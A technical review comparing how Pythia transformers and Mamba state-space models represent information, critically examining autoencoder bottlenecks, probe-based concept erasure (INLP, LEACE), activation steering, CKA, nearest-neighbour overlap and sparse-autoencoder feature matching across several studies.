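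The two coefficients measure different kinds of agreement. Pearson correlation $\rho$ shows only whether two curves rise and fall together. If one model's damage over four layers were 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other's 10, 20, 30 and 40, the correlation would be a perfect 1. Concordance also falls when the curves differ in level or scale:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\rho\, s_x s_y}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (m_x - m_y)^2},$$

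where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each curve. For the four-layer example, it is 0.04.

The published figures imply that the architectures agree least at the smallest bottleneck, $r = 64$, where concordance is about 0.74 times the correlation. If the two curves varied equally across layers, their averages would be about 0.83 standard deviations apart. If their averages were equal, one curve would vary about 2.2 times as much as the other. At $r = 512$, the averages would be 0.44 standard deviations apart in the first case, and one curve would vary 1.55 times as much as the other in the second.

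### What squared error preserves

The autoencoders learned to rebuild activations, not to preserve predictions. Squared error adds up over the principal components:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the squared error along component $i$ as a fraction of its variance. In the example with true and false sentences, rebuilding the irrelevant axis perfectly reduces the loss by 900, and rebuilding the label reduces it by 1. An autoencoder with $r = 1$ would therefore keep the irrelevant axis and lose the label, while still rebuilding 99.9% of the variance.

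If an autoencoder reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, the fraction of total variance it leaves unexplained is about $1 - w_1$ times the fraction it leaves unexplained outside PC1, where $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance. Delisle and Tan's sparse autoencoders left only 0.86% of Pythia-1.4B's total variance unexplained, but 22.7% of the variance outside PC1. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 0.04% and 33%.

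If the autoencoders in Ben-Artzy and Schwartz have one layer in and one layer out, as their description suggests, every rebuilt activation lies in an affine subspace of at most $r$ dimensions. Their squared error then can't be lower than that of keeping the top $r$ principal components. This makes the bottleneck test close to the retention test, except that it measures the model's output instead of a probe's accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that the 64 components after PC1 left 66% of the remaining variance unexplained, so a bottleneck of 64 discards most of the variance outside PC1.

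The output depends on errors in a different way. For a small error $\delta$ at the final layer, ignoring the final normalisation,

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top W_U^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top\big) W_U\, \delta,$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns activations into scores for each word. Errors that change the scores of likely words cost the most, whatever the variance in their direction. Quemy trained bottlenecks of 32 dimensions at GPT-2 small's final layer, some on plain squared error and some on an averaged version of this formula. The perplexity of the intact model was 29.3.

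| How the 32 dimensions were chosen | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Top 32 principal components | 269 |
| Quemy's nonlinear bottleneck, trained on squared error | 362 |
| The same bottleneck, trained on the approximate KL | 184 |
| An ordinary autoencoder, trained on the approximate KL | 78 |

With the same number of dimensions, the damage to a model's predictions depends heavily on the autoencoder's type and training target. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found that sparse autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output rebuilt activations less accurately than ordinary sparse autoencoders that did comparable damage to predictions.

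### Whether similar curves mean matched capacity

The damage from one trained autoencoder is an upper limit on the damage that $r$ dimensions must cause, because a better autoencoder might do less. This limit might be looser for one architecture than for the other, so two models with equal limits can have different true minimums. When Delisle and Tan set PC1 aside during training and added it back afterwards, their autoencoders did 10% less damage to Pythia-1.4B and 44% less to Qwen-2.5-7B, although the method stored one extra number per token. A dominant direction therefore seems to make ordinary training less effective. Mamba has a much weaker one, so training with squared error may make the transformer look slightly less compressible than it is. Neither Delisle and Tan nor Quemy tested an SSM, so the size of this bias is unknown.

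The reported bottlenecks also cover only heavy compression, keeping 3% to 25% of the models' 2,048 dimensions. In Quemy's six transformers, the final layer needed 70% to 90% of its width to bring perplexity within 5% of the intact model. In GPT-2 small, 34% of tokens needed only eight dimensions, while 39%, including most rare words, needed more than 128. Two models could therefore have the same average over tokens but treat rare words differently.

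Replacing one token's activation at a time makes the test less severe, because later layers can still use the intact activations of earlier tokens, through attention in Pythia and recurrence in Mamba. This could hide a difference in how much each model needs from a single activation.

Mamba's final layer remains the clearest difference. Compression does the most damage there, even though Hoang and colleagues report that the activations use fewer directions at that layer than in the middle of the network. The directions Mamba needs for its prediction may have little variance at the output, so squared-error training would drop them. Training the same autoencoder on the KL divergence would test this.

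The comparison also lacks a baseline for how similar two models' curves usually are. If damage follows the same trend with depth in most language models, whether rising or falling, almost any two of them would have highly correlated curves. Running the test on Pythia-1.4B and another transformer of the same size would show whether a concordance of 0.638 is unusually high.

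## Testing whether the model uses the directions a probe finds

A probe can read a concept from a layer even if the model never uses that concept, or uses it through different directions. *When and How Long?* (2026) describes such a case in language models that reason about calendar dates. A linear probe recovered the day of the year from one layer's activations almost perfectly, yet deleting the probe's direction had no effect on the models' answers. Performance was destroyed by deleting a four-dimensional subspace at the same layer, found with Distributed Alignment Search, which looks for directions that change the output as expected when their values are swapped between inputs. The angle between the probe's direction and this subspace was no different from the angle between random subspaces, which are nearly perpendicular in a large space.

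### Deleting a single direction

The usual test deletes the probe's direction from the running model. If $\hat{w}$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, each activation $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w},$$

and the remaining layers run on $h'$. Researchers take a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the model needs the concept, and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang argues that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion leaves the concept in the layer.

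To check this, Jiang trained a new probe on the activations after the deletion. Most of the experiments use small four-layer models trained on synthetic tasks. In the parity task, the model reads a string of bits and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. On this task, the original probe's accuracy in Mamba's last layer was 0.987, and the new probe's was 0.988. In a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, both probes scored 1.000. Across three tasks, five architectures and four training seeds, accuracy after one deletion was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs. In the cells Jiang checked, deleting all $K-1$ directions that a probe for $K$ classes can use didn't stop a new probe from recovering the labels either.

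Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe happens to read the first copy. Deleting that direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second copy without loss. The model's accuracy collapses if the later layers also read the first copy, but doesn't change if they read the second. The layer still contains $y$ in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model could do without it.

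Both outcomes occurred in the small models. On the bracket task, deleting one direction reduced accuracy by about a third, while the new probe did as well as the old one. On parity, the main text reports drops of at most 4.9%, but an appendix reports 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

The probe can also pick a direction along which the activations barely vary. Jiang divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before training a probe, then converts the probe's weights back to the original scale. This conversion gives extra weight to coordinates that hardly vary. In pretrained Mamba-130M on parity, the activations varied no more along the resulting direction than along a random one, so the 0.02% drop from deleting it is uninformative.

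### Deleting until no probe works

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) continues where single-direction deletion stops. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced it as a way to remove attributes such as gender from representations, and already warned that deleting one classifier's direction doesn't suffice because new classifiers can often recover the attribute. Elazar and colleagues (2021), whom Jiang credits with the idea, then used it to test what a language model needs. The full test has six steps:

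1. Train a linear classifier to predict the target from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, which consists of all the directions that don't affect its scores. For a yes-or-no target, this removes one direction.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains.
4. Repeat until no classifier beats chance, or until a fixed budget of directions runs out.
5. Delete all the collected directions at once in the running model and measure its accuracy on the task.
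6. Delete a random subspace with the same number of dimensions and measure again.

The control is to delete a random subspace of the same size, because on some tasks deleting many directions lowers accuracy whatever they hold. On the bracket task, deleting 100 random directions from the small transformer's 128 lowered its accuracy by 0.59. Deleting 32 random directions lowered it by only 0.04, compared with 0.83 for the 32 directions INLP found, so the comparison is more useful at 32 directions. On the other two tasks, parity and composing permutations, deleting random subspaces of 66 to 100 directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.04 on average in any of the five architectures.

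These costs are relative drops:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy after deletion}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{chance}}.$$

A drop of 0 means that accuracy is unchanged, and a drop of 1 means that it has fallen to chance. On parity, where chance is 50%, a drop of 0.71 takes a model from 98% accuracy to about 64%.

### Results in Pythia and Mamba

Jiang also fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M on the synthetic tasks, replacing their input embeddings and output layers. Both models have 768-dimensional activations. The next table gives averages over four fine-tuning seeds, with a budget of 256 directions. The bracket task has 11 classes, so chance is 9.1%.

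| Task | Model | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Relative drop in task accuracy | Drop for random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 140 | 98.1% | 53.8% | 0.71 ± 0.35 | 0.024 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 255 | 98.0% | 63.5% | 0.89 ± 0.19 | 0.013 |
| Brackets | Pythia-160M | 256 | 98.5% | 42.0% | 0.92 ± 0.10 | 0.418 |
| Brackets | Mamba-130M | 256 | 98.7% | 49.2% | 0.71 ± 0.15 | 0.103 |

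On parity, deleting the directions that INLP found removed most of both models' accuracy, while deleting random subspaces of 256 directions barely reduced it. Jiang concludes that the readable representations are "load-bearing". The gap is smaller on brackets, especially in Pythia, because 256 directions make up a third of the layer.

The ± values are standard deviations across the four seeds, and they are too large for us to rank the two architectures. On parity, the difference between 0.71 and 0.89 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.20, and on brackets the order reverses.

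The erasure was also incomplete, since only four of the 16 runs reached chance before the budget ran out. The averages and standard deviations fit only one split of those four: three Pythia runs on parity that stopped near 100 directions, and one Mamba run that stopped just short of 256. Jiang therefore treats the drops as lower bounds on the effect of complete erasure.

The parity result is less surprising than it looks because of where Jiang deleted the directions. Parity became readable only in Mamba's last two blocks and Pythia's last three. After the last block, only a normalisation and a linear output layer remain. The output layer is itself a linear classifier, so it can hardly read parity from the stream if no probe can. If Mamba's output layer does no better than the probe's remaining 63.5%, the relative drop has to be at least 0.72. The test is more informative when the directions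 are deleted in an earlier layer, because later layers could compensate for the deletion. The small transformer's drop of 0.83 on brackets came from deletion after the first of its four layers, so it is better evidence that the model depends on those directions.

One run of the small Mamba model on parity had the opposite result. INLP finished after 23 directions, a new probe scored 51.4%, and the model still solved the task without any loss. The directions were deleted at the last layer, so the output layer must have used information that the probe missed. Normalisation could explain this. Suppose the first of two coordinates is always 1, and the second is +1 or −1 for even strings and +3 or −3 for odd ones, with each sign equally likely. Both kinds of string have the same average activation, so a logistic-regression probe learns nothing. Rescaling each activation to length 1 turns the first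 coordinate into 0.71 for even strings and 0.32 for odd ones, which a linear output layer can separate. A nonlinear probe on the activations after deletion would test this explanation. The other three runs averaged a drop of about 0.62. Jiang doesn't treat the exception as a property of Mamba, because results vary widely between seeds.

All these models learned to track the target because training rewarded them for it. Jiang also probed Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B without any fine-tuning and found parity barely readable, with a best accuracy of 55% in Pythia and 56% in Mamba. So we can't tell from the erasure results whether a pretrained model uses facts in the way a fine-tuned one uses parity.

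### How many directions a concept occupies

A linear probe needs only one direction to read a yes-or-no target such as parity. Yet INLP deleted about 100 directions in most of the Pythia runs and over 250 in Mamba before its probes failed, if they failed at all. The rank at which a probe's accuracy levels off is therefore the number of directions that are enough to read a concept, not the size of the space the concept occupies. The layer may hold many other sets of directions that work equally well.

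The INLP count isn't the size of that space either. According to *LEACE* (2023), a projection $P$ makes a target unreadable to every linear classifier exactly when

$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0,$$

where $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the covariance between the activations and the labels. For a yes-or-no label, $\Sigma_{XZ}$ comes down to a single direction, the difference $\delta$ between the two class averages. Deleting $\delta$ alone is enough. In the two-coordinate example, $\delta$ points along $(1, 1)$, and deleting it turns $(y, y)$ into $(0, 0)$. So one direction can remove everything, provided it is the right one. With $K$ classes the requirement is at most $K-1$ directions, the same ceiling as for reading them.

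*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this on gender in word representations. Removing the direction between the class averages kept linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the rest of the space less.

INLP takes longer because a probe usually doesn't point along $\delta$. If both classes have the same Gaussian scatter, with covariance $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier has weights

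$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

which favours directions with little scatter. Suppose the two classes have average values of +10 and −10 on one coordinate, with a standard deviation of 3, and +1 and −1 on another, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The second coordinate separates the classes more cleanly, so the probe relies almost entirely on it. Deleting the probe's direction leaves the first coordinate nearly intact, and a new probe is still right more than 99.9% of the time. Deleting $\delta$, which runs mostly along the first coordinate, leaves nothing for a linear probe to read.

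If the scatter were equal in all directions, $w$ would point along $\delta$, and INLP could finish in one step given enough data. Unlike the rank of a probe, the INLP count therefore changes when the activations are stretched, so it reflects both the geometry of the concept and the anisotropy of the layer. The transformer's activations are more anisotropic, so it might need more deletions, all else being equal. In the pretrained models, the transformer needed fewer deletions for parity, but in the four-layer models it needed more, 96 on average compared with 72 for Mamba. Neither comparison supports a claim about architecture, because there were only four seeds per model and several runs were stopped by the budget.

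Even deleting the right direction can remove other information that varies along it. Earlier methods used orthogonal projections, which remove everything along the deleted direction. LEACE instead uses an oblique projection, which removes the target while changing the activations as little as possible. The difference could matter most in a transformer whose $\delta$ lies close to the dominant direction, where an orthogonal projection would remove a lot of unrelated variance.

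None of these linear methods guarantees that later, nonlinear layers can't recover the target. Jiang cites work by Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) in which protection against one kind of nonlinear classifier didn't carry over to another. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) first removes the linear part with a step based on LEACE, then learns a projection that makes the whole distribution of activations similar across classes. The researcher chooses the projection's rank as a compromise between removing the concept and preserving other information, so the rank can't serve as a measurement of the concept.

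A direct comparison of the two families would use LEACE to erase the same fact from a middle layer of Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B, then measure how much worse each model's predictions get. For a fact with $K$ possible values, LEACE would delete at most $K-1$ directions from each model's activations, so deleting the same number of random directions as a control should do little damage.

### The most readable layer and the most fragile one

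On the bracket task, deleting the probe's direction did the most damage in an earlier layer than the one where the probe was most accurate, so choosing a layer for intervention by probe accuracy would have picked the wrong one in both architectures. Mamba-130M's probe peaked at 99.0% in the last block, where deleting its direction reduced relative accuracy by 0.7%. The same kind of deletion four blocks earlier reduced it by 46%. Pythia-160M's probe peaked in the last of 12 layers, but deletion did the most damage four layers earlier, at 30%. In Pythia-410M, deletion also did the most damage before the layer where the probe peaked. These deletions remove a single direction, so they measure how fragile a layer is and don't establish whether the model needs the target there. Results also vary a lot across seeds, with standard deviations of about 20 points at the most damaging layer.

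Mamba's last blocks can still determine the output even though they are hard to disrupt. Jiang took the activation at the answer position from one input, inserted it into a run on another input with a different answer, and measured how far the output moved towards the first input's answer. In Mamba's second-to-last block, the swap recovered 97.5% of the difference on parity and 98.4% on brackets. This is expected because only one block follows, but it confirms that the stream carries the answer at that point, even when no single deletion reveals it.

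High variance didn't make a direction important in these models. Jiang compared each probe direction with random directions whose variance was within 20% of its own. Deleting the random directions never lowered relative accuracy by more than 0.004.

### Scaling coordinates in Mamba

Amplifying directions is another way to test whether a model uses them. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue that Mamba routes information through a small number of dominant activation subspaces, which limits its performance. Multiplying those activations by a constant while the model runs raised scores by an average of 8.27%. The conference abstract reports this average across five SSMs and six benchmarks, while the full paper reports it for seven SSMs.

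The method Sunku Mohan and colleagues used gives reasons to doubt that information in Mamba flows through a few subspaces, which might make the model look less evenly spread than the variance measures suggest. They first looked for an unusual layer in Mamba-130M by decomposing the model's parameters into sparsely used parts and computing the entropy of their attributions. Entropy spiked at layer 20 of 24. In that layer, they combined the vectors from the block's recurrent part into one vector of 768 numbers per text. They then selected the 668 numbers that varied most between inputs and set each to zero in turn to see how the model's next-token accuracy changed.

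The listed "subspaces" are numbered from 0 to 767, so each appears to be a single coordinate. Zeroing any one of 435 coordinates reduced accuracy by more than 2%, and the intervention multiplies these by 5. It multiplies another 155 coordinates, which had little effect when zeroed, by 2. In total it scales 590 of the 768 coordinates (77%), which is too many to call a narrow bottleneck.

Their controls also give mixed results. On IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following, the paper's text reports a gain of 17.5% from steering, but its table comparing steering targets gives 72.5% both for the unmodified model and for steering the selected coordinates at layer 20. In the same table, steering random coordinates scored 67.0% and steering high-variance ones scored 33.5%. These scores suggest that amplifying the selected coordinates did the least harm, but not that it helped.

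Deleting the selected coordinates as a group raised next-token accuracy from 63.5% to 78.0%, while deleting random ones lowered it to 50.0%. Sunku Mohan and colleagues attribute the gain to the layer concentrating information too heavily and overamplifying some coordinates. If so, amplifying those coordinates further should do harm. It is also hard to see why most of them are individually necessary if the model does better without the whole group. The long-context results also need caution, since the 130-million-parameter Mamba scores 100% on LongBench v2 with inputs cut to 256 tokens.

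The claim also rests on an ambiguous reading of entropy. The paper identifies the bottleneck by an entropy spike, while the slides by Sunku Mohan and colleagues define high entropy as diverse information flow and low entropy as a bottleneck. The effective rank they report is also highest at layer 20, at 7.59, compared with an average of 5.85 in layers 0 to 18. These figures come from the parameter decomposition, so they can't be compared with RankMe values in the hundreds. The slides place the bottleneck between 83% and 90% of the way through the network in five sizes of Mamba, so the entropy spike recurs across model sizes, whatever it measures.

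The results are compatible with the finding that Mamba's residual stream is more evenly spread than a transformer's, because they concern a vector inside a block and measure how much a coordinate affects the output rather than how much it varies.

Sunku Mohan and colleagues also retrained Mamba from scratch with changes meant to remove the bottleneck, and its long-context scores improved. They made several changes at once, including parallel recurrences whose states decay at different rates and a sparse form of attention, and didn't test them separately, so the improvement can't confirm the diagnosis.

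### Other interventions on both families

The same paper has one of the few causal comparisons of factual knowledge across the two architectures. Sunku Mohan and colleagues ablated knowledge-related coordinates in Mamba-130M and GPT-2 small and measured perplexity on factual prompts covering nine relations. Perplexity rose for all nine in Mamba, while in GPT-2 it fell for seven and rose by about 20% for the other two. They cite an increase of 394.1% for Mamba, but that figure matches a single relation, which links a programme to the network that first broadcast it. The average over the nine relations is about 198%.

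This is weak evidence that Mamba keeps facts in fewer places. The Mamba ablation removes the coordinates most sensitive to $\Delta$, the step size of its recurrence. GPT-2 has no $\Delta$, so the two ablations may not be equivalent. The comparison also has no random control, and removing most of Mamba's coordinates at layer 20 could raise perplexity whatever they contain.

Other researchers have studied which parts of each architecture do a given job. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), cited by Jiang, intervened on Mamba and found that it uses its short convolution, not its selective recurrence, to continue repeated patterns. Jiang's test suggests that Mamba's reliance on the convolution depends on the task. Mamba models trained without it lost 12.6 points on composing permutations and 6.8 on parity, but showed no significant change on brackets. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), also cited by Jiang,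 found that SSMs and transformers retrieve items from the context with the same two-stage mechanism, which gathers information and then aggregates it. They attribute the weaker recall of SSMs to smoother attention-like weights, which is consistent with Hoang and colleagues' location probes being less accurate on SSMs.

Differences in training can easily be mistaken for differences in architecture in such comparisons. Jiang trained Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B to track nested brackets and probed each for the type of the innermost open bracket. At first, the probe was near chance on one Pythia run and reached 81% on a Mamba run, but the two runs had also reached different accuracy on the task itself. Jiang then probed each model when it first reached a fixed task accuracy and again at the end of training, and all four probes scored between 84% and 87%.

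## Testing whether the two architectures hold the same concepts

Probes on two models can need the same number of directions to read a concept even if the models arrange that concept differently. Suppose a probe needs three directions to tell the six continents apart in both Pythia and Mamba. The activations for Europe might lie closest to those for Asia in Pythia and closest to those for Africa in Mamba, without affecting either probe's accuracy. To compare arrangements, researchers record both models' activations for the same tokens and check whether tokens that are close together in one model are also close together in the other.

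### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two clouds of activations without having to match up their coordinates. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations for the same $N$ tokens, one row per token, with the mean subtracted. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The tables $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ list the inner product of every pair of tokens in each model, and CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables. It equals 1 when one cloud is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other. The models can have different widths, because both tables are $N \times N$.

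A dominant direction distorts CKA because each principal component counts in proportion to its variance. If $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda'_j$ are the variances along the components of the two clouds, and $c_{ij}$ is the correlation between the tokens' coordinates along component $i$ in one model and component $j$ in the other, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \lambda'_j\, c_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \lambda_j'^2}}.$$

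The 1,000-dimensional cloud with a standard deviation of 30 along one direction and 1 along the others contains exactly the same information as a copy whose long direction has been shrunk back to a standard deviation of 1, but their CKA is only 0.07. CKA can also overstate similarity. If two models share that long direction and agree on nothing else, their CKA is 0.999, although the other 999 directions are unrelated.

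Ben-Artzy and Schwartz therefore whiten both clouds before comparing them:

$$\tilde{X} = X\,\Sigma_X^{-1/2}, \qquad \tilde{Y} = Y\,\Sigma_Y^{-1/2}.$$

Each covariance $\Sigma$ is computed from 10,000 tokens of ordinary web text and used to whiten the activations for T-REx sentences about one relation, such as genre. This whitening gives the general corpus equal variance in every direction, while the activations for a single relation keep their shape relative to the corpus. Whitening each relation with its own covariance would erase that shape. If there were fewer sentences than dimensions, it would also give any two models a perfect score, because their tables of inner products would be identical.

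Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B were much more alike within a single relation than over the general corpus, with or without whitening. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz paired each layer with the most similar layer of the other model and found that CKA without whitening averaged 0.78 for the relations and 0.52 for the corpus. This pairing raises both averages somewhat.

The high score within relations may come largely from the identity of the answer words, as with the probes on the same sentences. If the activations for each continent, such as "Europe", lie near one point, and the six points are about equally far apart, both tables contain the same six blocks and CKA is close to 1, regardless of what the models encode about continents. Computing CKA on the input embeddings of the same answers would show how much of the 0.78 comes from word identity.

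The number of sentences matters too, because unrelated clouds score above 0 when the sample is small. For two independent Gaussian clouds that both have participation ratio PR, the expected score is roughly

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{\text{PR}}{N + \text{PR}}.$$

Whitened clouds in 2,048 dimensions would therefore score about 0.17 by chance on 10,000 tokens, or 0.20 if the whitening used the same tokens. For a relation with 500 sentences, the chance level would be 0.17 if the whitened cloud had a participation ratio of 100, and 0.50 if the ratio were 500. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz don't report the number of facts per relation or a chance level. They found that CKA varied by only 0.15% on average between random subsets of 2,500 web tokens, but, as with the measures of spread, that doesn't rule out a bias. A control could pair each activation in Pythia with Mamba's activation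 for a randomly chosen sentence from the same relation. The unwhitened scores should be less biased, since Pythia's dominant direction keeps the participation ratio of its activations low.

### Nearest neighbours

Mutual nearest neighbours is a more local test. For each token $i$, it finds the $k$ tokens with the most similar activations in each model, $\mathcal{N}^X_k(i)$ and $\mathcal{N}^Y_k(i)$, and measures how many the two lists share:

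$$\text{m-KNN} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\lvert \mathcal{N}^X_k(i) \cap \mathcal{N}^Y_k(i) \rvert}{k}.$$

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz took 10,000 tokens of web text and used cosine similarity to find each token's $k = 10$ nearest neighbours in each model. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1% of neighbours. The overlap between Pythia and Mamba was high at matching relative depths, and neighbourhoods changed in parallel through the layers of both networks. Falcon-7B and FalconMamba-7B showed the same pattern. They plotted the values without listing them, so it is easier to see that the models overlap than by how much.

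The measure compares neighbours by cosine similarity, so it is invariant only to rotation and uniform scaling, though they describe it as invariant to global linear transformations. Consider a token at $(1, 1)$ and two possible neighbours, $(1, 3)$ and $(4, 1)$. The first is nearer, at an angle of 27 degrees against 31. After stretching the first coordinate by a factor of ten, the angles are 11 and 4 degrees, so the second is nearer. This sensitivity to stretching makes the high overlap more informative, because the two models stretch their activations very differently and still agree on which tokens are neighbours.

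Some of that agreement probably also comes from word identity. If both models place copies of the same word close together, a word that occurs 11 times in the sample has its ten other copies as neighbours in both models, which gives an overlap of 100%. The effect is weak for very common words. If "the" occurs 500 times and each model's ten neighbours are a random selection of the other copies, the overlap would average only about 2%. Excluding copies of the same word from the neighbour lists would measure agreement about meaning and context more directly. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz plotted randomly initialised models for comparison, which should capture part of the word effect, but they don't discuss those results.

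### How early the match appears

Pythia-1.4B came to resemble the finished Mamba-1.4B very early in training. After 5,000 steps, about 4% of the total, it was already as similar to Mamba as to its own final version, by both CKA and nearest neighbours. The global measures of spread settled much later.

The text itself probably determines these neighbourhoods, whatever the architecture. The measures may also reach their maximum early because they mostly capture simple properties, such as which word a token is. They barely change over the last 96% of training, when a model presumably acquires much of its factual knowledge. Without Mamba checkpoints, we also don't know whether Mamba settles as early.

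### Comparing individual features

CKA and nearest neighbours compare whole clouds of activations and don't identify which concepts match. Sparse autoencoders can identify matching concepts because they rebuild each activation from a few features in a learned dictionary. Each feature is active on only some tokens, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as the phrase "more or less".

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. They ran both models on a million tokens and matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature, from any layer, whose activity correlated most with it. These highest correlations averaged 0.681, compared with less than 0.2 for a random dictionary with the same number of features and the same sparsity.

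They also estimated the highest score they could expect by replacing Mamba with another Pythia trained from a different random start, and separately by retraining the autoencoders on the same Pythia.

| Where the best match came from | Pythia-160M | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba model of similar size | 0.681 | 0.792 |
| Another training run of Pythia | 0.725 | 0.847 |
| The same Pythia, with retrained autoencoders | 0.806 | 0.878 |

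For the small models, retraining only the autoencoder lowers the feature-matching score by 0.194 from a perfect score. Retraining the language model as well lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.044 more. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba scored within 0.05 of the best match in the second Pythia.

Changing the architecture may lower the correlation somewhat more than this comparison shows. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates in Mamba as in the second Pythia, and the best match tends to improve with more candidates. The result also depends on which model's features are being matched. The best matches for Mamba's features in Pythia had an average correlation of 0.74, slightly higher than the 0.71 for the second Pythia's features. Wang and colleagues attribute this to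 Mamba having more layers of simple features, which are the easiest to match.

Features with a best correlation close to 1 were mostly active on individual words, punctuation marks or digits. More abstract features typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8, often because two features that shared a theme were most active on different examples. Features below about 0.2 mostly had no clear meaning. The average is therefore a better measure of whether the architectures share simple features than of whether they share abstract concepts, and a low correlation doesn't establish that a concept is missing. Wang and colleagues couldn't identify any feature specific to one architecture.

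Mamba's features matched Pythia's slightly better than RWKV's, even though RWKV, like Mamba, is a recurrent model. Their average best correlation was 0.74 in Pythia and 0.71 in RWKV. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths, with a feature in layer $l$ of Pythia usually matching one near layer $2l$ of Mamba.

Mamba and Pythia also continued repeated patterns in similar ways, by storing information about each word together with the word before it. However, Mamba's short convolution wrote this information into the recurrent state one token late. A token-by-token comparison of Mamba's recurrent state with a transformer's activations might therefore miss a match unless one sequence is shifted by one position.

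### The claim that 99.98% of features align

Nagaraj and colleagues report a much stronger result, that 99.98% of Mamba-130M's features align with a feature in Pythia-70M. They recorded which features were active on each of ten million tokens of Wikipedia text and compared every cross-model pair by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They matched each of Mamba's 12,288 features to the most similar of Pythia's 32,768 and counted the pair as aligned if its similarity was above 0.35.

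Nagaraj and colleagues chose the 0.35 threshold after seeing that the best matches ranged from 0.234 to 0.411. A threshold of 0.45 would have given 0% alignment. A similarity of 0.35 is also not high. If two features are active equally often, it means that they share only 52% of their active tokens, and even the best match, at 0.411, would share 58%.

They ran no chance baseline, and the result depends heavily on how often features are active. Two independent features that are each active on a fraction $p$ of tokens have an expected similarity of

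$$J = \frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}.$$

If $p$ is 1%, chance gives 0.005, and 0.35 would be strong evidence of a match. If $p$ is 50%, chance gives 0.33. The paper doesn't report how often its features are active, and it counts a feature as active whenever its activation is above zero.

The distribution of scores is also suspicious. All but three of the 12,288 features had best-match scores between 0.35 and 0.41. Features that detect anything from common words to rare phrases should produce a much wider range, as they did for Wang and colleagues, who found correlations above 0.95 for more than a quarter of Pythia's features. A single Pythia feature that is active on nearly every token could produce such a narrow band, because its similarity to any Mamba feature would equal the fraction of tokens on which that Mamba feature is active. If most of Mamba's features were active on 35%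 to 41% of tokens, all of them would count as aligned without sharing any concept. Publishing activity rates and repeating the search with shuffled tokens would show whether this happened.

The dictionaries also differ in size, which Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge could bias the result. Pythia's larger dictionary offers more candidates for a match, which raises the scores, while Mamba's smaller one may force unrelated concepts into one feature. The researchers also describe their categories as partitions of the observed data rather than absolute standards. The study by Wang and colleagues used dictionaries of equal size and several baselines, so it is much better evidence that the two architectures share features.

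### Numbers and layer updates

Numbers allow a more exact test because their structure is known in advance. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the input embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. Every model they tested had patterns in these embeddings that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The same patterns appeared in the raw frequencies of numbers in text, so finding them in two models is weak evidence of what either has learned.

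A stricter test is whether a linear probe can recover a number's last digit from its embedding. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same ten billion tokens, using two optimisers. They scored the probes by Cohen's kappa, scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect accuracy.

| Model | Muon optimiser | AdamW optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
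| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not reported | near 0 |

Both Mamba-2 and the transformer learned the last digit well, and which one did better depended on the optimiser. Switching optimisers changed the transformer's score by 13 points, more than the gap between the two architectures under either optimiser.

The LSTM had the strongest repeating pattern but failed the probe test. Its embeddings of numbers with the same last digit varied so much along a few directions that they overlapped with those for other last digits. Adding residual connections raised its probe score from near 0 to 39. Transformers and Mamba both have residual connections, which may contribute more to their similar number embeddings than the choice between attention and recurrence.

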